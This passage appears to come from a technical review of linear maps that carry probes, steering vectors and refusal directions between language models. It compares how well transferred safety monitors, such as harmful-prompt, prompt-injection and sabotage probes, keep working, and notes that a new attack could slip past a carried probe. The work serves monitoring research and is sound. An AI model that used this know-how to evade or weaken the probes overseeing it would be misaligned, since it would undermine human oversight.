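Part of the apparent disagreement between models comes from a small number of very large values. When Murphy and Brostow compared the late-layer activations of language models from different families, the CKA similarity was 0.76. Clipping the values at the 95th percentile raised it to 0.88.

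The effect on steering seems smaller. Murphy and Brostow measured how closely a transferred vector's effects on words other than the intended one matched those of the target's own vector. For vectors taken from ordinary activations, the correlation was 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with a ridge map. For Jacobian-lens vectors, which rarely have outlier coordinates, it was 0.72 and 0.78 in late layers. In both cases, the rotation's correlation was about nine tenths of the ridge map's. If outliers seriously hindered rotations, we would expect the rotation to fall further behind on ordinary activations.

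### Should the dominant directions go?

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the mean from word vectors and then removing the few directions in which the vectors vary most. The idea is that these directions carry information common to many words, such as their frequency, and obscure finer differences in meaning. Doing the same to the representations of two networks would stop a few strong directions from dominating the fit between them.

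Removing the top directions didn't help in the one direct test. Murphy and Brostow removed the top ten from each model's Jacobian-lens vectors and refitted the rotation. On words left out of the fit, the cosine between the rotated vector and the target's own vector fell by 0.016 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.023). The loss is small, but the cosine would have risen if the word-vector remedy worked here. Whitening, which rescales directions instead of deleting them, improved the cosine.

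This test is weaker evidence about activations than it appears. At the depth tested, only one of the 17 models had an outlier coordinate in its Jacobian-lens vectors, while five had one in their activations. Removing dominant directions may help little where they aren't causing trouble.

In the single-language models of Zhou and colleagues, a rotation matched the strongest directions best, which is another reason for caution about deleting them. Deletion would discard the best-aligned part of the space, along with any part of a probe or steering vector that lies in it. It might be better to leave those directions out only while fitting the rest of the rotation, and keep them when transferring the probe or vector.

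One could run the missing experiment simply by fitting rotations on raw, centred and iteratively normalized activations, with and without the top few directions, and comparing how well the same probes work after each. Gemma would be a good target because it had the largest activations of the three models Sadeghi and Becker compared and was the only family with outlier coordinates even in its Jacobian-lens vectors.

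## When does a more flexible map do better than a rotation?

A ridge map has more freedom than a rotation, so it usually fits the anchors more closely, but probes and steering vectors transferred through it don't always work better. In one large comparison, ridge maps transferred probes worse than rotations did. In another, steering vectors transferred with ridge maps had side effects closer to those of native vectors.

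Restricting the map to a rotation usually helped with word embeddings. Zhou and colleagues, summarising that research, say the restriction made maps more stable and accurate than unconstrained linear maps. But the benefit depended on how researchers prepared the vectors. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that after iterative normalization, an unconstrained map translated slightly more words correctly from English to Spanish than a rotation did.

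### Between a rotation and least squares

There are useful maps between the two extremes. In 2018, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre set out a framework that builds a linear map from separate steps:

1. Whiten both spaces, so that the anchors vary equally in every direction.
2. Rotate one whitened space onto the other.
3. Reweight each matched pair of directions by how strongly the two correlate.
4. Undo the whitening, which gives the directions realistic variances again.

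Leaving out steps 1, 3 and 4 gives an ordinary rotation. Keeping all four can give least squares, as a short calculation shows. Write C_A for Σaᵢaᵢᵀ and C_B for Σbᵢbᵢᵀ, which describe how the anchors vary in each model, and C for Σbᵢaᵢᵀ as before. Whitening multiplies the source anchors by C_A^(−1/2) and the target anchors by C_B^(−1/2). The singular value decomposition used to fit the rotation is then

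C_B^(−1/2) C C_A^(−1/2) = USVᵀ,

where each number in S lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between two matched directions. Whitening the source, rotating, reweighting by S and restoring the target's variances gives

C_B^(1/2) USVᵀ C_A^(−1/2) = CC_A⁻¹,

which is the least-squares map. Dropping S leaves C_B^(1/2) UVᵀ C_A^(−1/2), the whiten–rotate–recolour map. It adjusts for each model's own variances but ignores how well the matched directions correlate. In the earlier worked example, where the target was a turned and stretched copy of the source, every correlation is 1, so this map also recovers the turn and the stretch exactly.

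The last step, undoing the whitening in the target, has a large effect. Suppose a strong direction has a standard deviation of 10 in the source and 20 in the target, and a weak one has 1 in the source and 0.5 in the target. Whitening turns the source vector (10, 1) into (1, 1). The last step then gives (20, 0.5), which is as typical of the target as the original was of the source. Without it, the weak component stays as large as the strong one.

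Murphy and Brostow note that as the ridge penalty grows, the ridge map becomes proportional to C. The Procrustes rotation also comes from C but discards its stretch. A heavily penalised ridge map keeps the stretch, so it isn't a rotation and favours directions in which both models vary strongly together.

### A closer fit but worse probes

Alpman and Altun compared these maps by using them to transfer probes between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), in all 30 directed pairs. The probes were mean-difference directions for four tasks: telling harmful requests from harmless ones, unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them, true answers from false ones, and hard mathematics problems from easy ones. They used between 600 and 20,000 neutral sentences as anchors.

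They fitted every map from the target to the source, used it to translate each target activation into the source space, and scored the result with the original probe. This is the correct rule for transferring a probe, so a wrong transfer rule doesn't explain why the ridge maps failed.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four tasks for two numbers of anchors. R² is the share of the variation in activations explained by a map fitted on 20,000 anchors, measured on 1,000 new neutral sentences.

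| Map | R² | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.23 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation with one scale factor | 0.41 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.58 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.64 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Ridge | 0.66 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge, a nonlinear version of ridge | 0.66 | 0.856 | 0.875 |

The rotation transferred the probes best, although it fitted the anchors worst. Adding a single scale factor to the rotation raised its R² from 0.23 to 0.41 but, as expected, didn't change any AUROC. The other maps still had a much higher R² than the scaled rotation, so scale explains only part of their better fit.

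Alpman and Altun tested a whitened rotation only with 600 anchors. Compared with the plain rotation, it raised the average cosine with the true activations from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowered the probes' AUROC from 0.878 to 0.851. At half depth, instead of the usual 60%, whitening lowered AUROC more, from 0.843 to 0.783.

These differences are modest and depend partly on the probe. With 600 anchors and probes trained by logistic regression, kernel ridge tied with the rotation at 0.82. With 20,000 anchors, the rotation led again, 0.863 to 0.848. The neural and kernel maps are also slower because they have to translate every prompt, which took about 1 to 20 milliseconds, compared with about 0.003 milliseconds for a probe carried by a linear map.

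### Does shrinkage explain the worse probes?

Alpman and Altun attribute the result to the way flexible maps treat weak directions. They ranked the directions in which the anchors vary by the amount of variance along each. The top quarter held 97.3% of the total variance, so mapping the other directions correctly barely reduces the squared error that a map is fitted to minimise. Weak directions also correspond less well between models. In all 120 combinations of model pair and task, source directions with more variance tended to correlate more strongly with their counterparts in the target.

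The ridge penalty therefore suppresses the weak directions. On average, the strongest quarter of directions kept 88% of their strength and the weakest quarter kept 12%. But probes lie partly in the weaker directions. The native truthfulness probe had 20% of its squared length outside the strongest quarter, and the native mathematics probe had 40%. With 20,000 anchors, transferred probes had an average cosine with their native counterparts of 0.43 for the rotation and 0.09 for ridge.

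The measurements of shrinkage are convincing, but three of the results don't fit the idea that shrinkage caused the loss of accuracy:

- The mathematics probe depends twice as much on the weaker directions as the truthfulness probe, yet replacing the rotation with ridge cost it only 0.014 of AUROC, compared with 0.060 for truthfulness.
- Between 600 and 20,000 anchors, the ridge probes' cosine with the native ones fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while their AUROC rose.
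- Whitening strengthens weak directions instead of shrinking them, and it also made the probes worse.

The probe law suggests another cause that would apply to both maps. With a whiten–rotate–recolour map from the target to the source, a probe w becomes

C_B^(−1/2) UVᵀ C_A^(1/2) w.

The last operation divides by the target's standard deviations. If the rotation is slightly wrong, it puts part of the probe in directions where the target varies little, and the division enlarges that part. Ridge also divides out the target's variation, although its penalty limits this in the directions where the target varies least. A probe with this variation divided out would naturally have a low cosine with a native mean-difference probe, which doesn't divide anything out.

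A related experiment supports this explanation. On the first 12 model pairs, Alpman and Altun gradually changed the source probe for truthfulness from a mean difference to a direction with the source's variation divided out. The AUROC of native probes fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, but that of transferred probes fell from 0.82 to 0.60. Dividing out variation seems to make a probe depend on directions that the two models don't share. The experiment changed the probe and not the map, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happens with ridge.

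### Where ridge does better

Murphy and Brostow compared the same kinds of map on steering. They fitted each map on the Jacobian-lens vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 directed pairs of language models from different families. To measure side effects, they again correlated the mapped vector's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own vector.

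They also transferred word vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, and SDXL, which generates them. A vector for *elephant* minus *dog*, for example, could make Qwen3-VL report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

| Test | Rotation | Whiten–rotate–recolour | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, middle layers | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
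| Intended word becomes the top prediction, middle layers | 95.5% | – | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL names the new object, equal strength | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL names the new object, each map at its own chosen strength | 87% | – | 84% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 60% | 66% |

Ridge reproduced the side effects better, but the rotation was better at producing the intended word. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge on the intended word in 49 of the 56 pairs. Both results matter for a safety tool, because a refusal vector should make the model refuse and affect the rest of its behaviour as a native vector would.

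The Qwen3-VL results show that the choice of steering strength can decide whether ridge or a rotation does better. At the strength that suited ridge, ridge led by 13 points. The rotation needed a greater strength, at which ridge had already started to do worse, and when the strength was chosen separately for each map, the rotation was slightly ahead. Ridge's lead in SDXL is stronger evidence that flexibility helps, although Murphy and Brostow used a ridge map to choose the common strength there. Between video classifiers, the rotation had 98% of ridge's effect, so the advantage of flexibility also depends on the models.

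The whiten–rotate–recolour map closed most of the gap in side effects. Apart from the penalties, it differs from ridge only in omitting the reweighting by S, so most of ridge's advantage must come from adjusting the variances of the two spaces. Murphy and Brostow also conclude that ridge gains by rescaling each model's axes, not by skewing them.

### Did the two studies whiten differently?

Whitening helped in one study and hurt in the other, perhaps simply because only one of them undid it after mapping. Murphy and Brostow did undo it, since their formula ends by multiplying by C_B^(1/2). They also blended each covariance with a uniform one and chose the amount of blending by how well the map worked on held-out words.

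Alpman and Altun don't give a formula for their whitened map, but they probably undid the whitening too. The map's output had a higher cosine with real source activations than the rotation's output did, which would be unlikely if the output were still whitened. Even if they didn't undo it, the probe would still be divided by the target's standard deviations, because undoing the whitening in the source changes only the C_A part of the formula.

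The two studies differ more clearly in whether the maps were fitted to the kind of data they later transferred. Murphy and Brostow fitted and tuned their maps on word vectors, then used them to transfer other word vectors, so a closer fit made the transfer more accurate. Alpman and Altun fitted and tuned their maps on neutral sentences, then transferred directions for harmfulness, truth and difficulty. Those directions may account for very little of the variation among neutral sentences, so a map can fit the sentences well and still distort the directions.

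### What accounts for the conflict?

The number of anchors can't explain the rotation's lead in Alpman and Altun's study. Its lead over ridge grew slightly, from 0.016 to 0.021, as the number of anchors increased from 600 to 20,000. Kernel ridge gained more from the extra anchors but remained behind the rotation.

Murphy and Brostow found that ridge reproduced side effects better than a rotation, and by a similar margin whether the vectors were activations or the output-facing vectors of the Jacobian lens.

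The choice of score explains part of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues' affine map had a squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the rotation, but matched fewer translated sentences. They suggest that retrieval depends on angles, which a rotation preserves, whereas all the maps minimise distance. But the cosine between a mapped anchor and its partner also measures an angle, and ridge scores better on it. The angles that a rotation preserves are those among the mapped vectors themselves. These help determine whether a sentence can be told apart from similar ones, and may also help determine whether one particular word becomes the top prediction. Side effects averaged over thousands of words probably depend more on the broad structure of the space, which ridge fits well.

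It is less clear whether flexible maps suit writing to a model better than reading from it. The formulas give some reason to expect this. The whitened map's last step divides a probe by the target's standard deviations, which enlarges errors in weak directions, but multiplies a steering vector by them, which shrinks those errors. However, when Zhou and colleagues inserted English activations into models of other languages, their affine map did worse than their rotation.

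In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a much larger failure of linear regression. They mapped features from a labelled sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B into other models, so that a user could steer those models toward a concept chosen by its label. They fitted the maps on 500,000 passages of text. The steering score is the increase in the share of outputs that express the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. When they steered several layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once, the rotation scored 85, linear regression 7 and random directions 2.

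In a separate test, Puri and colleagues looked for the Llama feature that matched a given concept. The rotation nearly always ranked the right feature first, while regression did little better than chance. Regression had done well with 10,000 passages and got much worse with more, so its poor result wasn't due to too few anchors. Some of the rotation's lead may come from preprocessing, since they mention normalizing the vectors' lengths only for the rotation. A ridge map with a well-chosen penalty might also have done better than their regression.

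The best-supported explanation is the kind of text used as anchors. Alpman and Altun tested a shortcut that skips the map and trains a ridge regression to predict the source probe's score from the target's activation. On each anchor the score to predict is wᵀaᵢ, so the regression gives the direction

(C_B + αI)⁻¹Cw.

A ridge map gives this same direction under the probe law, so the shortcut is a ridge map with a penalty chosen separately for each probe. Comparing the shortcut with the rotation shows how ridge depends on the anchors. The table gives the average AUROC over the four tasks, with at most 600 anchors.

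| Anchors | Rotation | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| A mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages | 0.880 | 0.867 |
| Unlabelled prompts from each task's own domain | 0.902 | 0.903 |

Ridge caught up with the rotation as the anchors became more like the prompts the probe had to score. The rotation improved too, but less. When the anchors vary in the property the probe measures, a map has to preserve that property to fit them well.

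This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, who recovered the full native effect of a refusal direction using ridge maps fitted partly on the kind of prompts the direction was meant for. It also agrees with Murphy and Brostow, who used words to transfer words. Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders with affine maps. But an autoencoder has to work on general text, so ordinary text is already the right domain for it.

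However, a flexible map may not do better than a rotation even with suitable anchors. Alpman and Altun found that the two tied, and the regression of Puri and colleagues failed even though they fitted and evaluated it on text from the same collection. Even in a tie, a rotation is more practical because one map works for every probe, whereas the shortcut needs a new regression for each.

One experiment could separate the effect of the anchors from the effect of using a direction for reading (as a probe) or writing (as a steering vector). It would carry a single mean-difference direction, such as one for harmful requests, between the same two models and test it in both uses. It would compare a rotation, a whiten–rotate–recolour map and a ridge map, each fitted once on neutral sentences and once on unlabelled requests. The steering strength would have to be chosen separately for each map, and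 the scores would have to include side effects as well as the intended effect. If ridge did worse than the other maps only when fitted on neutral sentences, and did so in both uses, the anchors would be the cause. If it did worse as a probe but not as a steering vector, with either set of anchors, the cause would be the difference between reading and writing.

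## What must the prompts used to fit the map cover?

Marchisio and colleagues found that word vectors for two languages are harder to align when they come from different kinds of text. A related mismatch can affect a map between language models if the map is fitted on prompts unlike those the tool has to handle. Correcting this is much easier than retraining word vectors on better-matched text, because both models stay fixed and only the map has to be refitted, by running better prompts through them.

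### Same models, different anchors

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchors matters by changing only the anchors and keeping the models and tools the same. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a ridge map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. They used the maps to transfer a refusal direction, a sentiment probe and a correctness direction between models. The correctness direction is the activation on the right answer to a multiple-choice question minus the mean activation on the wrong ones, averaged over 50 questions. To answer a new question, they picked the candidate answer whose activation lay furthest along this direction.

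The basic anchors were 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including mathematics, programming and law. Further anchors were unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on: for refusal, 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions; for correctness, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test; and for sentiment, 256 reviews. None of these prompts was used to define the tools or appeared in the tests.

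| Anchors | Refusal | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and the tool's own kind of prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The tool's own kind of prompts alone | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |

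The refusal and correctness columns give recovery. The baseline for correctness is choosing the model's most probable answer, so a negative figure means the carried direction did worse than this baseline. The target's own sentiment probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal, whether they were drawn in the target model or carried over from the source, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the refusals. A nonlinear kernel map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered 54%, the same as the ridge map, which suggests that a more flexible map can't make up for prompts missing from the fitting set.

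Refusal needed very few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones, recovery averaged 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%, so a small sample can still give a poor result. These figures come from one steering strength per target. With the full set of extra prompts, the carried direction had 95% of the native effect over the whole range of strengths.

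In one case, Armstrong and colleagues mapped a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.1-70B, added it to the model's activations and asked for three jobs related to programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. When the prompts used to fit the map included harmful and harmless ones, it refused, as it did under its own refusal direction.

These prompts are not quite unlabelled. Fitting the map uses no labels, but someone has to choose harmful and harmless prompts, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a refusal direction needs no other supervision.

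Correctness on ARC, a set of school science questions, needed more examples. Recovery rose from 16% to 43% with the answers to 10 questions from each test, to 77% with 50, and to 88% with 200. It started low even though the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, because those had no answers attached and the correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer. Anchors can therefore match a tool's topic but fail to cover it if their text has a different form.

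Better anchors helped less with removing refusal than with inducing it. Recovery for removal rose only from 71% to 82%, probably because removal has to erase the direction at every layer, while the direction and the map both came from a single layer. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer and used it to transfer that layer's direction, the transferred directions recovered 101% of the effect of the target's own per-layer directions.

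### What a ridge map does to a missing direction

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a proposition that explains why the anchors matter so much. Suppose that on both the anchors and the prompts that define the tool, the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus noise:

h_B = Lh_A + b + noise.

Let δ be the source tool, a difference between mean activations. The target's own tool is then Lδ on average, because the offset b cancels. Write C_A for Σaᵢaᵢᵀ, as before, and α for the ridge penalty. On average, the ridge map carries δ to

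LSδ, with S = C_A(C_A + αI)⁻¹.

Along each principal direction of the anchors, S keeps the share λ/(λ + α) of the tool, where λ again measures how much the anchors vary in that direction. The carried tool differs from the native one by

LSδ − Lδ = −αL(C_A + αI)⁻¹δ.

The coverage score is the fraction of the tool's length that survives S:

c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

It lies between 0 and 1, and computing it takes no labels from the target. The angle θ between the expected carried and native tools satisfies

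sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖L‖‖δ‖ / ‖Lδ‖.

Here ‖L‖ is the most L can stretch a unit vector, so κ is at least 1 and is large if L shrinks the tool compared with other directions.

The bound has a short proof. Along each principal direction, the kept and lost shares add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. Summing over all directions shows that the lost part of the tool has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). L can stretch this part by a factor of at most ‖L‖, and dividing by the length of the native tool gives the bound.

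The bound is tight only when coverage is nearly complete. With the full set of extra prompts, c averages 0.995 for refusal, which limits the angle to about 6 degrees if κ is 1. With ordinary questions, c averages 0.88, and any κ above 2.1 makes the right-hand side larger than 1, so the bound no longer limits the angle.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose the source's first coordinate stands for a prompt's topic and its second for harmfulness, and the target is the source turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The anchors are two harmless prompts that differ only in topic:

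| Anchor | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |

With α = 2, the ridge map has rows (0, 0) and (0.8, 0). It sends the harmfulness direction (0, 1) to (0, 0) instead of the correct (−1, 0). The anchors never vary in harmfulness, so they can't determine where that direction should go, and the coverage score is 0.

Suppose the fit also includes two prompts on the same topic, a harmful one at (0, 1) and a harmless one at (0, −1). Their partners are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The map's rows become (0, −0.5) and (0.8, 0), so it sends (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0). This vector points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, which matters little because the user chooses the steering strength separately.

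The coverage score is only 0.5, but the tool's direction carries over exactly because the tool lies entirely along one principal direction and so shrinks evenly. A tool with components along both principal directions, such as (1, 1), ends up 13 degrees off. A low score is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the transfer will fail.

With real activations, the mapped vector for a tool that the prompts don't cover is rarely exactly zero. Some noise remains, and scaling it up to a normal steering strength gives a vector that could point in almost any direction.

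The same loss affects a probe w carried by the probe law, whose formula contains Cw = Σbᵢ(aᵢᵀw). Here aᵢᵀw is the probe's score on a centred anchor. If the probe gives every anchor the same score, centring makes every aᵢᵀw zero, so the carried probe is also zero.

### The score in practice

Armstrong and colleagues compared coverage with recovery in more than 16,000 runs. For refusal, the relation looked like a threshold. Runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for both correctness tests and 0.45 for sentiment.

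This test is less demanding than it seems from the number of runs. The average refusal score was 0.46 with mathematics anchors, 0.88 with ordinary questions and at least 0.96 with every richer set. Most of the runs below 0.8 therefore probably came from the mathematics maps, and even without computing anything, one would have expected those maps to fail.

The threshold also differs between tools. With ordinary questions, the TruthfulQA direction scored lower than the refusal direction (0.64 versus 0.88) but had higher recovery (77% versus 54%).

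For a fixed set of anchors, coverage didn't predict which pairs of models would have higher recovery. With ordinary questions as anchors, the rank correlation between coverage and refusal recovery was −0.05, although average recovery ranged from 12% for tools carried into Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for those carried into Gemma-2-2B. This is unsurprising, because coverage depends almost entirely on the source model. The target affects it only through the choice of α, and it doesn't include κ, which measures how the particular pair treats the tool.

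### Why maps failed across domains

Coverage also helps explain an earlier failure of transfer that looked fundamental. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted ridge maps between 20 pairs of models on TruthfulQA questions and applied them to school mathematics problems. R² fell from 0.34 to −3.83, and from 0.26 to −1.73 in the opposite direction. They concluded that "distinct reasoning domains occupy geometrically orthogonal latent subspaces".

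The later study by Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern across nine domains. At mid-depth, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. But a single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, almost as good as the specialised maps on their own domains. The correspondence between the two models therefore doesn't have to change from one domain to the next, and the specialised maps failed on the other domains because they had to extrapolate.

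The domains may still use different directions, since one linear map can handle several perpendicular subspaces at once. If they do, anchors from one domain don't cover the directions used by another. Either way, the practical rule is to include anchors from the domain where the tool has to work.

A negative R² can also exaggerate the damage to a tool. R² compares a map's error with the spread of the test prompts' activations around their own mean. A map fitted on trivia questions tends to predict activations near the trivia mean, so if the activations for mathematics problems are far from that mean, every prediction misses by a similar large amount. If the squared distance between the two means is twice the spread, and the map captures neither that distance nor any of the variation, R² is 1 − (2 + 1) = −2.

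Maps fitted on randomly paired activations from all nine domains had almost nothing useful to learn, and their R² was −1.44. A constant offset therefore probably contributed to the drop to −1.94, and may account for much of it. Such an offset cancels in a mean-difference direction, but the drop can't all be harmless, because the maps fitted on mathematics alone recovered only 2% of refusal.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also reports negative R² for rotations within a single domain, −0.56 for TruthfulQA and −1.29 for mathematics. Those rotations had no scale factor or offset, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a rotation would transfer a tool.

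### Does the result hold for a rotation?

The proposition concerns ridge maps, but a similar calculation works for an orthogonal map. Suppose the target is an exact rotation R of the source, so that bᵢ = Raᵢ for every centred anchor. The matrix C is then RC_A. Writing C_A as VΛVᵀ, where V holds the principal directions and Λ the values of λ, gives

C = (RV)ΛVᵀ,

which is already a singular value decomposition. Dropping the directions with a singular value of zero leaves

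Q = RP,

where P projects onto the directions in which the anchors vary. The map carries δ to RPδ instead of Rδ. Since R preserves angles, the error is the angle between Pδ and δ, so

cos θ = ‖Pδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

If we define coverage for a rotation as c = ‖Pδ‖/‖δ‖, then sin θ equals √(1 − c²) exactly, with no factor κ. The map again sends any direction completely absent from the anchors to zero.

Software that fills in the missing directions instead of dropping them can reverse a tool's effect. With the two harmless anchors in the example above, a rotation that maps harmfulness to (−1, 0) and a reflection that maps it to (1, 0) both fit perfectly. Which one the software returns determines whether the tool steers the model toward refusal or away from it. An exact reversal is unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

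The two maps differ in weakly covered directions. If the extra anchors had been at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), the rotation would still have carried harmfulness exactly to (−1, 0), but the ridge map would have kept only 1% of its length. The rotation is therefore better when the data are clean. When the data are noisy, such small variation may not determine the right direction, in which case the rotation will carry that part of the tool at full length to the wrong place.

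If the models correspond linearly, a ridge map's output approaches the correct tool as the anchors cover that tool more strongly, but a rotation's output does so only if the true relation is a rotation.

### Neutral and varied anchors for rotations

Sadeghi and Becker fitted both kinds of map only on neutral sentences. The ridge maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in new neutral sentences but only 13% to 47% in texts about truthfulness or sentiment. Steering vectors transferred with these maps had 44% to 93% of the native effect, and Sadeghi and Becker suggest that part of the loss may come from the maps.

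For probing, a rotation fitted on the same sentences did about as well as ridge in 10 of 12 cases. The two sentiment probes carried into Gemma did worse, keeping 57% and 76% of the native above-chance AUROC, compared with 86% and 91% under ridge. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotation or add texts about the two concepts to the anchors, so their results don't separate poor coverage from other causes.

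Alpman and Altun varied the anchors used to fit a rotation. The table gives the AUROC of their mean-difference probes with up to 600 anchors of each kind, on their four core tasks and on prompt injections from a different collection than the one used to build the probe.

| Anchors | Four core tasks | Truthfulness alone | Unfamiliar prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prose | 0.878 | 0.806 | 0.781 |
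| Program code | 0.881 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| Dialogue | 0.866 | 0.778 | 0.884 |
| Text in ten other languages | 0.878 | 0.812 | 0.899 |
| Equal mix of the four | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.887 |
| Unlabelled prompts from the task's own domain | 0.902 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

The mix raised AUROC on the injections by about 0.10 and left the core tasks almost unchanged. Six hundred mixed anchors also beat 5,000 sentences of neutral prose, which reached 0.849, so variety mattered more than quantity. But the test had only 116 prompts. Allowing for the choice of both prompts and models, the 95% interval for the 0.10 gain runs from almost zero to 0.21.

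Dialogue and foreign-language text account for most of the improvement on injections. But dialogue alone lowered the truthfulness score, which is a reason to prefer the mix when several probes use the same map.

Drawing anchors from each task's own domain produced a gain of about 0.02 on the core tasks, mostly from truthfulness. The truthfulness anchors used the same question-and-answer template as the test, which Alpman and Altun say contributed to the gain. This is consistent with the ARC result, where anchors on the right topic but without answers helped little.

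One experiment by Alpman and Altun seems to count against the need for coverage. They predicted that logistic probes would transfer worse when more of the probes' weight lay outside the anchors' strongest directions, but the correlation was about zero. Removing the weight outside those directions improved the truthfulness probe by 0.066 but made the unsafe-prompt and mathematics probes worse by 0.091 and 0.121.

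That test used the same kind of anchors throughout and compared different probes and models. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, coverage also failed to rank pairs of models when the anchors were fixed. Both results indicate that coverage helps decide whether a set of anchors is adequate, but is a poor guide to which of several transfers will work best with that set. The removal experiment shows that the anchors' weaker directions can also be worth keeping.

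### Hazards that nobody can sample

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that covering a tool requires knowing where it operates. This is easy for refusal, because public collections contain thousands of harmful requests. It is harder for a probe that detects deliberate sabotage, because the anchors would have to include situations in which the source and target models both represent sabotage internally, and perhaps nobody knows which prompts cause this in a new model.

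A similar problem arises when a tool's original texts are lost or private. Transfer is most useful then, but those texts would have been the ideal anchors. Similar prompts from other datasets are a realistic substitute. With them, Armstrong and colleagues' refusal and correctness tools recovered 73% to 88%.

General variety in the prompts offers less protection for a ridge map. A map fitted on eight of the nine domains still had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth. Alpman and Altun found that mixed anchors helped a rotation with unfamiliar injections, but they haven't tested specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a rare hazard might occur.

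The coverage score can reveal a shortage of suitable anchors before anyone relies on the carried tool, but it applies only to the tool's own direction. A new kind of attack could produce activations in a region where the two models correspond differently, and a probe could then miss the attack despite a high score.

An untested remedy would be to run the source tool over a large pool of unlabelled text and add the highest- and lowest-scoring passages to the anchors. This would increase variation along the tool's direction without anyone having to write examples of the hazard. But if the hazard never occurs in the pool, the highest-scoring passages will be false alarms, and the map may learn to transfer whatever those passages have in common.

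## Which safety tools still work after being carried to another model?

Probes that detect a property of the prompt, such as a harmful request, often work almost as well in a new model as probes trained on that model. Probes that predict what the model will do work only to the extent that the two models behave alike. Steering vectors usually keep a useful part of their effect, but studies measure this effect too differently for their figures to be easily compared. A sparse autoencoder carried to another model is a useful starting point for further training but isn't ready to use as it is.

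### Probes for properties of the prompt

The table gives Alpman and Altun's median AUROC over their first 12 model pairs, with rotations fitted on 600 neutral sentences. The last column shows results for logistic regression, tuned by cross-validation on the source model's data.

| The probe separates | Native mean difference | Carried mean difference | Share kept above chance | Carried logistic probe |
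|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard from easy mathematics problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True from false answers | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

The share of performance a probe keeps after transfer depends on which native probe it is compared with. For truthfulness, the transferred mean-difference probe keeps only 74% of the performance of the best native probe, which is logistic. The mathematics probe keeps nearly all of its performance, but the native version was weak.

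AUROC also doesn't show how many unsafe prompts a monitor catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is what matters to someone running it. On XSTest, with thresholds that flagged about 5% of safe prompts, carried mean-difference probes caught 81% of the unsafe ones and native probes caught 86%. Logistic probes caught 80% in their own model and 51% after transfer. These thresholds were set on other safe XSTest prompts. When Alpman and Altun set them on safe prompts from a different dataset, the carried probe flagged 31% of safe XSTest prompts. The native probe flagged 27%, so most of that error comes from the threshold rather than the map.

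Transferring a probe saved little labelling. A carried probe did as well as the best native probe trained on about 4 labelled prompts for XSTest, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for mathematics. Averaging the carried probes from several source families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on the three tasks with a real gap. But for these tasks, anyone who can label a few dozen prompts in the new model has little reason to transfer a probe.

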